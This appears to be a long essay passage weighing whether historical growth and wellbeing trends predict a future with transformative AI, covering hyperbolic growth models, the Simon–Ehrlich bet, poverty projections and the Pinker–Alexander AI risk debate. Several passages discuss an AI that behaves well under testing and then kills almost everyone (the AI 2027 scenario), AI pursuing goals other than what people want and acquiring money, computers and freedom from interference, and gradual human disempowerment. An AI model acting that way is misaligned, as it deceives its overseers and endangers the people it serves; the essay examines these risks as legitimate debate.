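The other approach explains the whole record with one process that keeps speeding up. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. Two farmers need two ploughs, but they can use the same method of ploughing. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them.

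Kremer adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that for most of history extra food increased the population but did not make people richer for long. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. In Kremer's simplest model, the population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size.

The same relationship for output, Y, is:

dY/dt = aY²

The left side is the increase in output per year, and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. The equation is easiest to solve by following 1/Y, which falls by the same amount, a, every year. If output starts at Y₀, then after t years 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − at, which means:

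Y = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

The denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(aY₀), and output becomes infinite. If output starts at 1 and grows at first by 1 percent a year, then a is 0.01 and output becomes infinite after 100 years.

| Year | Output | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 4 | 4% |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% |
| 93.75 | 16 | 16% |
| 96.9 | 32 | 32% |

Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years (50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on). With ordinary exponential growth of 1 percent, output would reach only 2.7 times its starting level in that time. Growth stays at or below 4 percent for the first 75 years, so someone living through the early decades could easily mistake this for an ordinary economy. It passes 30 percent only about three years before the end.

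Kremer's population data fit the equation well until recently. In 10,000 BC there were about 4 million people, and the population was growing by less than 0.005 percent a year. By year 1 there were 170 million, growing by about 0.06 percent a year, and by 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2 percent. Over the whole record, annual growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people.

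Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people lacked even boomerangs and bone needles. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. He calculates a 1 in 24 chance that the four surviving regions would fall into this order at random.

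That supports the loop, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did, which could explain some of the ranking.

### The date when output becomes infinite

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to world population and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. Population growth has instead slowed, from about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to about 1 percent by 2020.

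*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) makes the most careful attempt. It uses a more general equation, dY/dt = sY^(1+B), in which s is a constant and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential when B is 0 and follows the example above when B is 1. Any B above 0 makes output infinite at a finite date. Roodman then adds depreciation and random shocks, so the model produces a range of possible histories, such as one in which an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

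Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, which means that each doubling of output takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. Half of the model's simulated futures reach infinite output by 2047. According to Davidson, the model's median date for the first year of 30 percent growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as natural resources. When he added natural resources to a related model and let production deplete them, output rose steeply and then crashed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that the instability could lead to collapse as well as explosive growth.

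The model fits most of the record closely but misses the two periods that matter most here. Roodman checked each observation against a forecast based only on earlier data. The model underestimated output during the industrial revolution, in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has overestimated it by a growing margin since 1960. The model does much worse with income per person. Because income stayed low for millennia and then rose suddenly, the fitted curve is so steep that a typical simulation reaches infinity by 6600 BC.

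The forecast date also keeps moving later. Hanson fitted a simpler hyperbolic curve in 2000 and got 2004. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's median forecast was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047. The date moved almost as fast as time passed, which suggests that the process behind the curve has stopped.

### Why the loop stopped

The most likely reason is that richer people began to have fewer children. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, rising income increases population growth in poor societies and reduces it in rich ones. Technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so incomes rise until families get smaller. Davidson dates this change to about 1880 in developed countries. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to figures Roodman cites.

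From then on, new ideas still raised output, but the extra output made people richer and better educated instead of increasing the population. Davidson argues that hyperbolic models should therefore overestimate growth after this change, and they do. The explanation fits the facts, but it was available only after growth had slowed.

The end of the loop explains why growth stopped speeding up, but not why it then held steady. Davidson's preferred explanation is that ideas have been getting harder to find while the number of researchers has kept growing. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured how much harder in a 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Their estimate for the US economy, which Roodman reports, implies that each time technology doubles, sustaining the same rate of improvement takes nearly nine times as much research. The research workforce grew fast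 enough to make up for this, partly because the population was growing.

Davidson thinks it about 75 percent likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady rise in incomes. If he is right, the 2 percent trend is unlikely to last even without AI. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, so the number of researchers, and therefore incomes, will probably grow more slowly too. Roodman adds that standard growth models produce steady growth only when economists assume that something else, such as technology or population, grows steadily. By contrast, Jones and Tonetti's model, in which automation produced most past growth, predicts that growth will gradually accelerate rather than slow.

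### How AI could restart the loop

Davidson begins with an extreme case in which a company announces robots that can do any human job for less money. Higher output could then lead to more AI systems, which would raise output further, as additional people once did. Growth sped up the last time the supply of labour depended on output, so Davidson expects it to speed up again. Erdil and Besiroglu build on this argument.

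On this view, explosive growth would be the return of an old pattern, while anyone who forecasts steady growth is assuming that the pattern of the past 150 years will continue after its cause is gone. This is the best argument for using the longer window. It depends on AI being able to replace people, and Davidson agrees that nobody should trust the hyperbolic models otherwise.

Growth could accelerate even if new ideas keep getting harder to find. When an economy can multiply both its machines and its workers, output can grow exponentially without new ideas. Research spending can then grow exponentially too, which keeps ideas coming, and each new idea makes the whole economy grow faster. Roodman calculates how much harder past discoveries would have to make new ones to stop this acceleration. In his example, the measure of this effect, which is negative when past discoveries make new ones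 harder, would have to be below −9, while data from Bloom and colleagues suggest it is about −3.

Growth may have stopped accelerating because ideas suddenly became much harder to find in the twentieth century, with smaller families playing little part. If so, AI workers might not restart the acceleration. But Davidson found that in various growth models, smaller families would have ended the acceleration even if research had stayed much easier. He still considers the question open, and models that already contain the loop are not an independent test of it.

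There is also no sign yet of explosive growth in economic data. The economist William Nordhaus looked for one, and Davidson accepts his negative result as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would arrive by about 2041. This conflicts slightly with Roodman's median estimate of 2043, and Nordhaus's evidence seems stronger because it concerns the present economy. Weak links could delay explosive growth further or prevent it.

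In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He multiplied a chance of over 30 percent that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a chance of over one-third that such AI would then cause explosive growth. AI progress since 2021 makes the first estimate look low, but it has much less bearing on the second, which depends on bottlenecks in the rest of the economy.

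### A smooth acceleration or a few sudden steps

The claims so far about growth before 1800 depend on poor data. Historians roughly agree on past population, but largely because they have copied and adjusted one another's estimates. Output figures are even less reliable. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and fills in most of the values before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

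Roodman tested whether such errors matter by making all the early figures much lower, then much higher. The median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. The test is reassuring about errors that all run in one direction, but less so about the shape of the curve, because both changes leave a smooth acceleration in place.

Ben Garfinkel challenges that shape in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* As Davidson describes the argument, the growth rate may have been low and roughly steady until the industrial revolution, risen once over several centuries, and then levelled off. Garfinkel also doubts that new ideas were the main driver of growth before then. Growth in world output does seem to have accelerated from 1500 to 1900, but a single gradual rise in the growth rate would produce the same pattern. Most research on long-run growth also treats the industrial revolution as a distinct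 change, and Roodman's failure to predict it supports that view.

Karnofsky's best guess, in *A note on historical economic growth*, is that the data fit an accelerating feedback loop reasonably well but ambiguously. Davidson thinks the loop played an important part and that something else changed around the industrial revolution. The quality of the data makes it hard to claim more.

If growth accelerated smoothly, extending the curve implies a further rise, but if it moved in steps, we can't tell from past growth when the next one will come. Counting the start of farming, there have been two large steps in about 12,000 years, which would make another one unlikely in any particular century. Davidson replies that anyone who rules out a third step must explain why the first two happened and no more will. This is fair, but it moves the argument from the growth record to AI, because a forecaster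 who believes in steps needs a specific reason to think that AI would cause one.

Research on productivity offers some support for changes of pace, though much smaller ones. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages, and that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If an economy starts at 100 units and adds 2 a year, its growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent over 50 years. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts of productivity also follow this pattern. Changes of pace may therefore be fairly common, with growth slowing between them.

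### Whether past accelerations are a precedent for 30 percent growth

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) reviewed Davidson's report and accepts that growth has sped up enormously. He notes that this conclusion does not depend on the disputed early estimates. People cannot survive below a certain income, so incomes cannot have grown at modern rates for long before 1870. Growth of 2 percent a year for 350 years, for example, would mean that people started out a thousand times poorer.

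He rejects the next step of treating the rise in growth from 0.3 to 3 percent as a precedent for a rise from 3 to 30. If early growth was really 0.03 percent, the same reasoning would make 300 percent growth seem possible, and if it was zero, there would be no limit. History clearly shows that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, but a rise of nearly 30 points would be new. At 30 percent a year, incomes would be about 700 times higher after 25 years, whereas Americans today are about 100 times richer than people on the edge of starvation.

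Davidson replies that ruling out faster growth because it is unprecedented would have been a mistake in the past. Growth of 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent around 1900 were both faster than anything on record at the time. He also suggests that a large increase in output might need less new infrastructure than it seems. Average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, and some people already spend over $1 million, so giving everyone the goods and services those people buy would be a hundredfold increase. This example is less convincing than the historical one, because rich people spend much of their money on well-located land and other people's time, which the world could not supply to everyone.

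Jones also expects political resistance. Governments already struggle to protect workers and businesses from change at ordinary growth rates, and airline owners would not welcome a technology that made aircraft worthless within a few years. Davidson thinks the rewards for removing such obstacles would be huge, and that one country willing to do so might be enough.

Whether to compare growth rates by their ratio or their difference depends on what caused the earlier accelerations. In a loop like Kremer's, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so it is natural to compare rates by their ratio, such as a tenfold increase. If the industrial revolution was a single step with its own causes, we can infer little from its size about the next step, and a forecast of 30 percent growth has to be based on estimates of what AI can do and how quickly people can build more of it.

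## The view that past gains in wellbeing justify optimism

Some writers treat the two-century rise in human wellbeing as a reason for optimism. The best known is the psychologist Steven Pinker. Others include the late physician Hans Rosling, the late economist Julian Simon and, with more reservations, Max Roser, who founded the research website Our World in Data.

Our World in Data's *A history of global living conditions* covers 200 years. The table gives commonly used estimates. Those for the early 1800s are reconstructed from scattered records, but the changes since then are much larger than any plausible error.

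| Measure | Early 1800s | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Children who die before their fifth birthday | more than 40% | about 4% |
| People in extreme poverty | a majority | about 10% |
| Adults who can read and write | about 10% | about 87% |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 30 years | about 73 years |

Much of the improvement is recent. In the World Bank feature *Past, Present, and Future*, Mahler (2026) estimates that about 60 percent of people lived in extreme poverty in 1950, on less than $3 a day at today's prices. According to *Truth Serum*, life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) puts deaths of children under five at 4.9 million in 2024, less than half the number in 2000. But the decline has slowed by more than 60 percent since 2015, so a forecaster who extended the pre-2015 trend would have predicted too few deaths.

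### From a record to a forecast

Data can show whether life has improved. Rosling called the habit of checking such data "factfulness", and Pinker, in *Enlightenment Wars*, argues that most people who deny progress do so because they don't know the data. A forecast that life will keep improving also requires a reason to think that the causes of past progress will persist.

Pinker is optimistic because he thinks progress comes from solving problems. Knowledge accumulates, since people who have learned how to prevent a disease do not have to rediscover how, and institutions such as science and democratic government help societies notice and correct their mistakes. He borrows the physicist David Deutsch's idea that problems are inevitable but solvable, and that solutions create new problems that people must solve in turn.

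In a conversation on the website Human Progress, its editor Marian Tupy adds that the new problems are usually smaller than the old ones. Better farming ended famines but led to obesity, and the drugs that now treat obesity cause some muscle loss. Tupy says this is not a hard rule, and Pinker agrees with the observation. Much of the optimists' case depends on it, because a long record of solutions is a good reason to expect more progress if each solution leaves a smaller problem behind. People who worry about AI think it could create a bigger problem than any it solves, and the record contains no such case to learn from.

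Many optimists defend a weaker claim, that life can keep improving if people act, which the economist Paul Romer calls conditional optimism. Pinker writes that the future "depends entirely on what we do now", and Rosling called himself a "possibilist". Even strong critics of Pinker accept this claim. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* endorses Romer's idea and notes that Pinker cites it in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

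Conditional optimism is a good answer to fatalism, but to be a forecast it needs an estimate of how likely people are to act in time. Without that estimate, it is compatible with either a wonderful century or a terrible one, depending on whether they act. In a 2018 essay adapted from the book, Pinker offers some encouraging cases: governments ended most nuclear tests in the atmosphere, dealt with the hole in the ozone layer, and cut nuclear arsenals by 85 percent.

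More recent evidence is mixed. In 2019 Pinker thought that the forces behind modern progress had "gained too much momentum to be shifted into reverse overnight". In February 2025, on the Existential Hope Podcast episode *Steven Pinker On Why the Future Looks Better Than You Think*, he argued that progress is real but not automatic. Talking to Tupy later, he accepted that democracy and test scores have declined and war deaths have risen over the past two decades or so, though war deaths remain below their level in most of the later twentieth century. These setbacks don't cancel 200 years of gains, but they do mean that the people and institutions meant to handle AI are not obviously getting better at their job.

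### A bet on the price of metals

Optimists also point out how often predictions of disaster have failed. Their favourite example is a bet that Simon offered the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980. Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources and drive up their prices, while Simon expected people to find ways around any shortage. Ehrlich chose five metals, $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay him any increase in their combined price over ten years, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay Simon any decrease. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

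Simon reasoned that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people then use less of it, look for new deposits, invent substitutes and recycle. He thought these responses would eventually leave the price lower than before the shortage.

Ten years was too short to test this. Hannah Ritchie observes in *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) that both men had theories about the long run, while prices over a decade depend heavily on politics and the state of the economy. If the bet had ended a year earlier, nickel and chromium would have cost more than in 1980. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski's *Luck or Skill?* (2009) replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would usually have won. Gale Pooley and Tupy replied in *Luck or Insight?* (Human Progress), which instead measures the price of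 the metals in hours of work.

| Analysis | How it measures prices | Ten-year bets | Share Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Dollars, adjusted for inflation | 98 | 38.8% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hours of blue-collar work | 110 | 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | Hours of blue-collar work | 73 | 69.9% |

(Pooley and Tupy left out war years because the original contract would have been void if the United States had been at war when it ended.)

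Between 1900 and 2019, blue-collar pay rose about eight times as much as the price of the metals, so an hour's work bought far more metal. Workers gained, but mostly because wages rose, which does not show that metals became easier to find. The inflation-adjusted price is a better test of Ehrlich's claim about scarcity. By that measure, his winnings would have averaged only 10.5 percent per bet, or about 1 percent a year, far less than the steep rise he predicted.

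Ritchie's long-run figures are more informative than any version of the bet. The world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year as in 1900, yet the prices of the five metals have hardly changed. The choice of period still makes a small difference. Kirchner finds in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Simon would have won the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that China's rapid industrialisation then pushed many prices up. By 2024, copper and chromium were more expensive than in 1980, while an index of 42 commodities was lower.

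In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed another bet, on a list of mostly environmental trends. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare. Ehrlich and Schneider's list had mixed results in later evaluations, while nearly all of Simon's preferred measures, such as life expectancy and food supply, improved. Both sides could have claimed support from the trends they cared about.

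Simon's mechanism seems sound for metals. It relies on a higher price serving as a warning while there is still time to respond. So whether his success carries over to AI depends on whether AI's dangers would also become apparent early and gradually.

### Pinker's case against an AI catastrophe

Pinker thinks the fear that AI will annihilate humanity belongs with the failed predictions. In the 2018 essay he compares it to the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers malfunction on 1 January 2000, because old programs stored only the last two digits of the year. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Almost nothing went wrong, even in countries and small businesses that had not prepared.

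That comparison puts warnings about AI in a reference class of false alarms. But some predictions of disaster failed because people believed them. Governments restricted the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, for example. A forecaster would have to separate warnings that were wrong from warnings that led people to prevent the disaster before using the failure rate of past warnings to dismiss a new one.

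Pinker's arguments about AI itself therefore matter more. One fear is that a highly intelligent machine will want power. He replies that intelligence and the urge to dominate occur together in humans because of how we evolved, and that a designed intelligence need not combine them. Another fear is that a machine will do great harm by pursuing a harmless goal too literally. In the standard example, an AI built to make paperclips uses people as raw material. Pinker says this would require engineers brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The machine would also have to be able to rewire brains yet make elementary mistakes about what people want.

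Pinker develops the point about engineering in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), where he answers the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He accuses Russell of imagining a technology without safeguards and then announcing that it needs them. Pinker says that no one builds a complex machine to serve a single goal at any cost, and that even his food processor has a safety guard.

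These are good arguments against the worry that a machine will be dangerous because it misunderstands its instructions, but they are weaker against the worry that it will understand what people want and pursue something else. Such a machine could be dangerous without an evolved urge to dominate, because money, computers and freedom from interference would help it reach almost any goal.

The argument also assumes that testing would reveal the problem. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, an AI behaves well until people believe they have made it safe. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with this story as an example of what Pinker finds hard to believe. The scenario may be very unlikely, but an argument that relies on testing cannot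 rule it out. The wellbeing data could not provide any warning either, because in this story they would look better than ever just before the disaster.

One of the scenario's co-authors, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In September 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates are a spectator sport, and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He grants that AI has real dangers but stands by his view that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous".

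Pinker's main argument in the letter is against treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Economists make a similar point when they count physical experiments among the weak links that could limit growth.

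In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that each generation of AI models has been better than the last at nearly everything. The models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, so it makes sense to call them more intelligent. He then lists Pinker's own predictions. Pinker wrote in 2019 that many experts thought the prevailing methods had "hit a wall", and he called AI that would displace humans a sci-fi fantasy. By Alexander's account, Pinker also doubted in 2022 that larger models would stop failing at sums like adding one trophy to two, and in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. Later models learned to do the sums, and one from OpenAI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

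Alexander is right about the pace of progress. Pinker repeatedly assumed that the limits of existing systems would apply to future ones, which is also extrapolation, and a poor kind in this field. But a machine can solve a mathematics problem without observing anything, so the Navier–Stokes result does not refute Pinker's claim that the need for experiments will hold AI back elsewhere. Greater ability also does not by itself show that AI will turn on people, so someone could accept Alexander's whole list and still think a catastrophe improbable.

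Pinker also objects to putting numbers on such risks. Nobody can rerun history and count the outcomes, so he regards a stated probability as a report of the speaker's confidence. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes his newer phrase for such probabilities, "moods with decimal points". The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a confident judgement that the risk is tiny. Governments and companies still have to decide how much caution is justified, and any decision implies some view of the odds.

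He also resists talk of doom because it can do harm. Fear of weapons that Iraq did not have helped to justify the 2003 invasion, and people who think humanity is finished may stop trying to prevent disasters. But he and Alexander disagree less in practice than their letters suggest. Robbins notes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

### What AI could do for health

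Optimists can also argue that AI would strengthen the causes of past progress. Medicine is the best example, because many gains in health came from discoveries. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He argues that a fairly small number of breakthroughs, such as new ways to edit genes, drive much of the progress in biology, and that large numbers of AIs working as researchers could make them far more often. His estimate already allows for the time that experiments and clinical trials take.

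Amodei has a commercial interest in the prediction, but part of it has a precedent. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. Working out one in a laboratory could take months or years. If AI can similarly speed up other slow steps in research, life expectancy could rise faster than it has in the past.

How much this would help depends on whether people are ill for lack of discoveries. Nobody knows how to cure Alzheimer's disease or many cancers, so discoveries could help there. But according to WHO, most deaths before the age of five are already preventable with proven, cheap treatments and access to good health care. A family that cannot afford an ordinary antibiotic gains little from the invention of a better one. UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026) lists 60 countries that risk missing the United Nations' 2030 target for under-five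 deaths, and 42 percent of the world's young children live in them.

AI could still help in those countries, for example by diagnosing patients where there are few doctors. But someone would have to pay for the clinics, medicines and staff to treat them. The health gains from AI could therefore come first to older people in rich countries, even though the largest gains of the past two centuries came from saving children. Extending AI's gains to children in the poorest countries depends a good deal on whether those countries get richer, and the record on that is less encouraging than the headline figure.

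### Extending a total and extending its parts

The number of people in extreme poverty fell from 2.3 billion in 1990 to 831 million in 2025. If that average fall of 2.9 percent a year continued, the number would be about 540 million in 2040. But in Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025), Roser reports a World Bank projection in which the number falls only to 793 million by 2030 and then starts to rise. Our World in Data's *The world has made huge progress in reducing extreme poverty* puts the projected figure for 2040 at about 932 million.

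The two forecasts differ because one extends the trend in the world total and the other extends each country's trend. In 1990 most of the world's poorest people lived in countries that were about to grow quickly. More than two-thirds of people in China and Indonesia were extremely poor, and today fewer than a tenth are. India, Bangladesh and other Asian countries also made large gains. Once a country has almost no extreme poverty left, it cannot reduce the world total much further.

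Most people still in extreme poverty live in economies that have barely grown. Income per person in Madagascar is about the same as in 1950. It is also below the poverty line, so even dividing the country's income equally would leave everyone extremely poor. When the population of a country like this grows, the number of poor people grows too.

The total number of poor people can mislead. Suppose 1.5 billion poor people live in fast-growing countries, where their number falls by 8 percent a year, and 500 million live in stagnant countries, where their number rises by 2 percent a year.

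| Year | Poor people in fast-growing countries (millions) | Poor people in stagnant countries (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 283 | 743 | 1,026 |
| 30 | 123 | 906 | 1,029 |
| 40 | 53 | 1,104 | 1,157 |

The total almost halves in the first 20 years. A forecaster who expected it to halve again would predict about 526 million in year 40, less than half the true figure. The trend in each group of countries continues at exactly the same rate, but the total starts to rise because the stagnant countries come to make up most of it. A trend can therefore reverse without a structural break in any of the processes behind it.

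Mahler finds that between 1980 and 2019, at least 85 percent of the world's extremely poor people lived in countries that had reduced poverty over the previous decade. Now more than half live in countries where poverty has increased. If countries stay on their present paths, the share of the world's population in extreme poverty will rise from about 10 to about 15 percent by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people.

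The world's extreme poverty rate could rise even if the rate fell in every country, because populations are growing by nearly 2.5 percent a year in countries with a lot of extreme poverty and by 0.5 percent elsewhere. For example, suppose a billion people live in poor countries where half are extremely poor, and 7 billion live in other countries where 4 percent are. With those growth rates, if extreme poverty fell over 25 years to 45 percent in the poor countries and 3 percent in the others, the world rate would still rise from 9.8 to 11 percent.

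The country-by-country forecast is also an extrapolation. It uses official growth forecasts up to 2030, then assumes that each country will keep growing at its average rate for 2015 to 2024, a period that includes the pandemic, with no change in inequality. Roser stresses that the result is not a prediction, since many countries that escaped extreme poverty did so by breaking out of stagnation. The same method, applied to China before its rapid growth began, would have missed much of Asia's rise. Breaking the trend down by country shows that fewer and fewer countries are left where the past decline in extreme poverty can continue, but it doesn't show which country will start growing quickly next.

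Critics also dispute the population figures behind the projection. Nigeria last held a census in 2006, and some researchers think it has 170 to 180 million people instead of the official 220 to 230 million. Ethiopia's statistical office puts the country's population at 109 million, while the World Bank puts it at 132 million. If Nigeria has 50 million fewer people than the official figure and 40 percent of Nigerians are extremely poor, the world has 20 million fewer extremely poor people than estimates based on that figure suggest. Smaller populations would also mean higher income per person if the estimates of total output are right.

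Correcting such errors would mostly lower the number of poor people in every year, including the starting year. The rise after 2030 would disappear only if the projections also exaggerate future population growth or understate economic growth. They may exaggerate population growth, since birth rates in Nigeria seem to be falling faster than expected. Several corrections of this kind could greatly shrink the projected rise of about 140 million poor people between 2030 and 2040, but they would not bring back the rapid decline of the years after 1990.

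The causes of that decline are also disputed. The economist Angus Deaton told a largely hopeful story of escape from poverty and early death in his 2013 book *The Great Escape*. In a 2024 essay for the International Monetary Fund, *Rethinking My Economics*, he doubts a claim he used to make, that globalisation was responsible for the huge fall in world poverty, and he thinks trade had little to do with the fall in India. In 2023 he and Anne Case also reported that from 2010 to 2019, American death rates kept falling among adults with a college degree but rose among those without one, a reversal that was not visible in the overall average.

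The dispute over trade affects what to expect from AI. If Asian countries escaped poverty largely by selling goods made with cheap labour to richer countries, then AI and robots that replace such labour could prevent Madagascar or Malawi from doing the same. If better policies at home were the main cause, these countries may still be able to escape poverty, and AI could help by giving farmers, teachers and officials expert advice at little cost. Amodei hopes that AI will make poor countries grow much faster, but he is less confident of this than of the medical breakthroughs.

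## The view that past gains cannot vouch for a future with transformative AI

Someone can accept that the record of human progress is accurate and still doubt that it is much of a guide to life after transformative AI. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, Karnofsky agrees that life has improved rapidly since the industrial revolution, but asks whether growing knowledge generally makes life better or whether the improvement is "a potentially unstable fact about the weird, short-lived time we inhabit". People who share this doubt think the record justifies less confidence than optimists take from it, but they need not expect life to get worse.

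### What farming did for ordinary people

Most charts of progress start late. Karnofsky counted 73 figures in the part of Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that shows the world getting better. Six begin before 1700 and only one before 1300, and that one shows the size of the world economy. So he tried to extend the comparison to the time before farming, using archaeology and studies of hunter-gatherers in recent times. The table combines figures from two of his essays, *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* and *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*

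| Measure | Hunter-gatherers | Farming societies before 1800 | Rich countries today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who die before age 15 | about 35%, over 50% in some estimates | similar | under 1% |
| Average height of men | 1.60–1.68 m | 1.64–1.69 m (Europe) | about 1.75 m (US) |
| Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year | 42 to 330 in three nomadic groups | perhaps double the nomadic rate at first | 0.3 to 6.6 (Western Europe) |

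People in rich countries today are much better off than either of the earlier groups. But thousands of years of farming seem to have done little for the average person. Child mortality looks flat from about 400 BC until the modern era. Incomes rose a little in the ancient world, did not grow overall between 500 BC and AD 1000, and then rose about 20 percent by 1300 and another 20 percent by 1700. Some things improved towards the end of this period, such as the murder rate in Europe, which fell from about 1300. But Karnofsky finds it plausible that for most of the period people became richer and more powerful without becoming better off.

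Karnofsky thinks the arrival of farming probably made life worse. Nomads cannot accumulate much property and tend to have temporary leaders, whereas settled farming societies had permanent rulers. Most early farming states also seem to have had slaves. He found no clear offsetting benefit for the average person, although farming did support far more people.

The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the two precedents for a change as large as transformative AI, and the agricultural revolution was probably bad for ordinary people for a very long time. Two cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they rule out the idea that a great increase in humanity's productive power has always made life better.

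Karnofsky acknowledges that the evidence about early farming is thin. He found no good data on mental health, friendship or job satisfaction, and his estimate that three-quarters of people were nomads before farming is a guess. Some studies of skeletons put prehistoric life expectancy at only about 20 years, compared with about 35 for recent hunter-gatherers and for Sweden in the 1750s. Karnofsky gives these studies little weight because other researchers question their methods. If the studies are right, he might conclude that health improved slowly throughout history, which would make him more inclined to expect technology to keep making life better. Good evidence that hunter-gatherers were very happy could make him less inclined to expect this.

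An optimist could also reply that farming is the wrong precedent. Pinker credits progress to science and to institutions that correct their mistakes, and early farmers had neither. This is a good reply, but it leaves the optimist with a much shorter record. The gains from modern science cover two or three centuries within a single regime, so they cannot show what happens to those gains when the regime changes.

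The usual charts also leave out animals. Karnofsky calls factory farming a "massive negative development", and he excludes animals from his own charts because including them would make the overall trend too hard to judge. Someone who cares only about human wellbeing can set this aside, but factory farming still shows that those with no power over an economy can fare worse as it becomes more productive. Some people fear that humans could end up in a similar position.

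### Why governments and companies have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not function without people. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also simply because the systems need their work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

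For over a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies produce what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money by doing work that companies need. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what companies produce.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make governments more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to pay for schools, extend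 rights or worry that its police might disobey.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear along with their communities. If AI systems create and spread ideas, a destructive ideology might survive without healthy human followers.

The closest existing example is a state that lives on oil revenue, which political scientists call a rentier state. Because its government does not need to tax its citizens, it can become more independent of them, but it can still look after them. Kuwait and Qatar spend heavily on their citizens' health and education while giving them limited political power, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. However, oil states still depend on human officials and soldiers, so they do not show what would happen if that dependence ended too.

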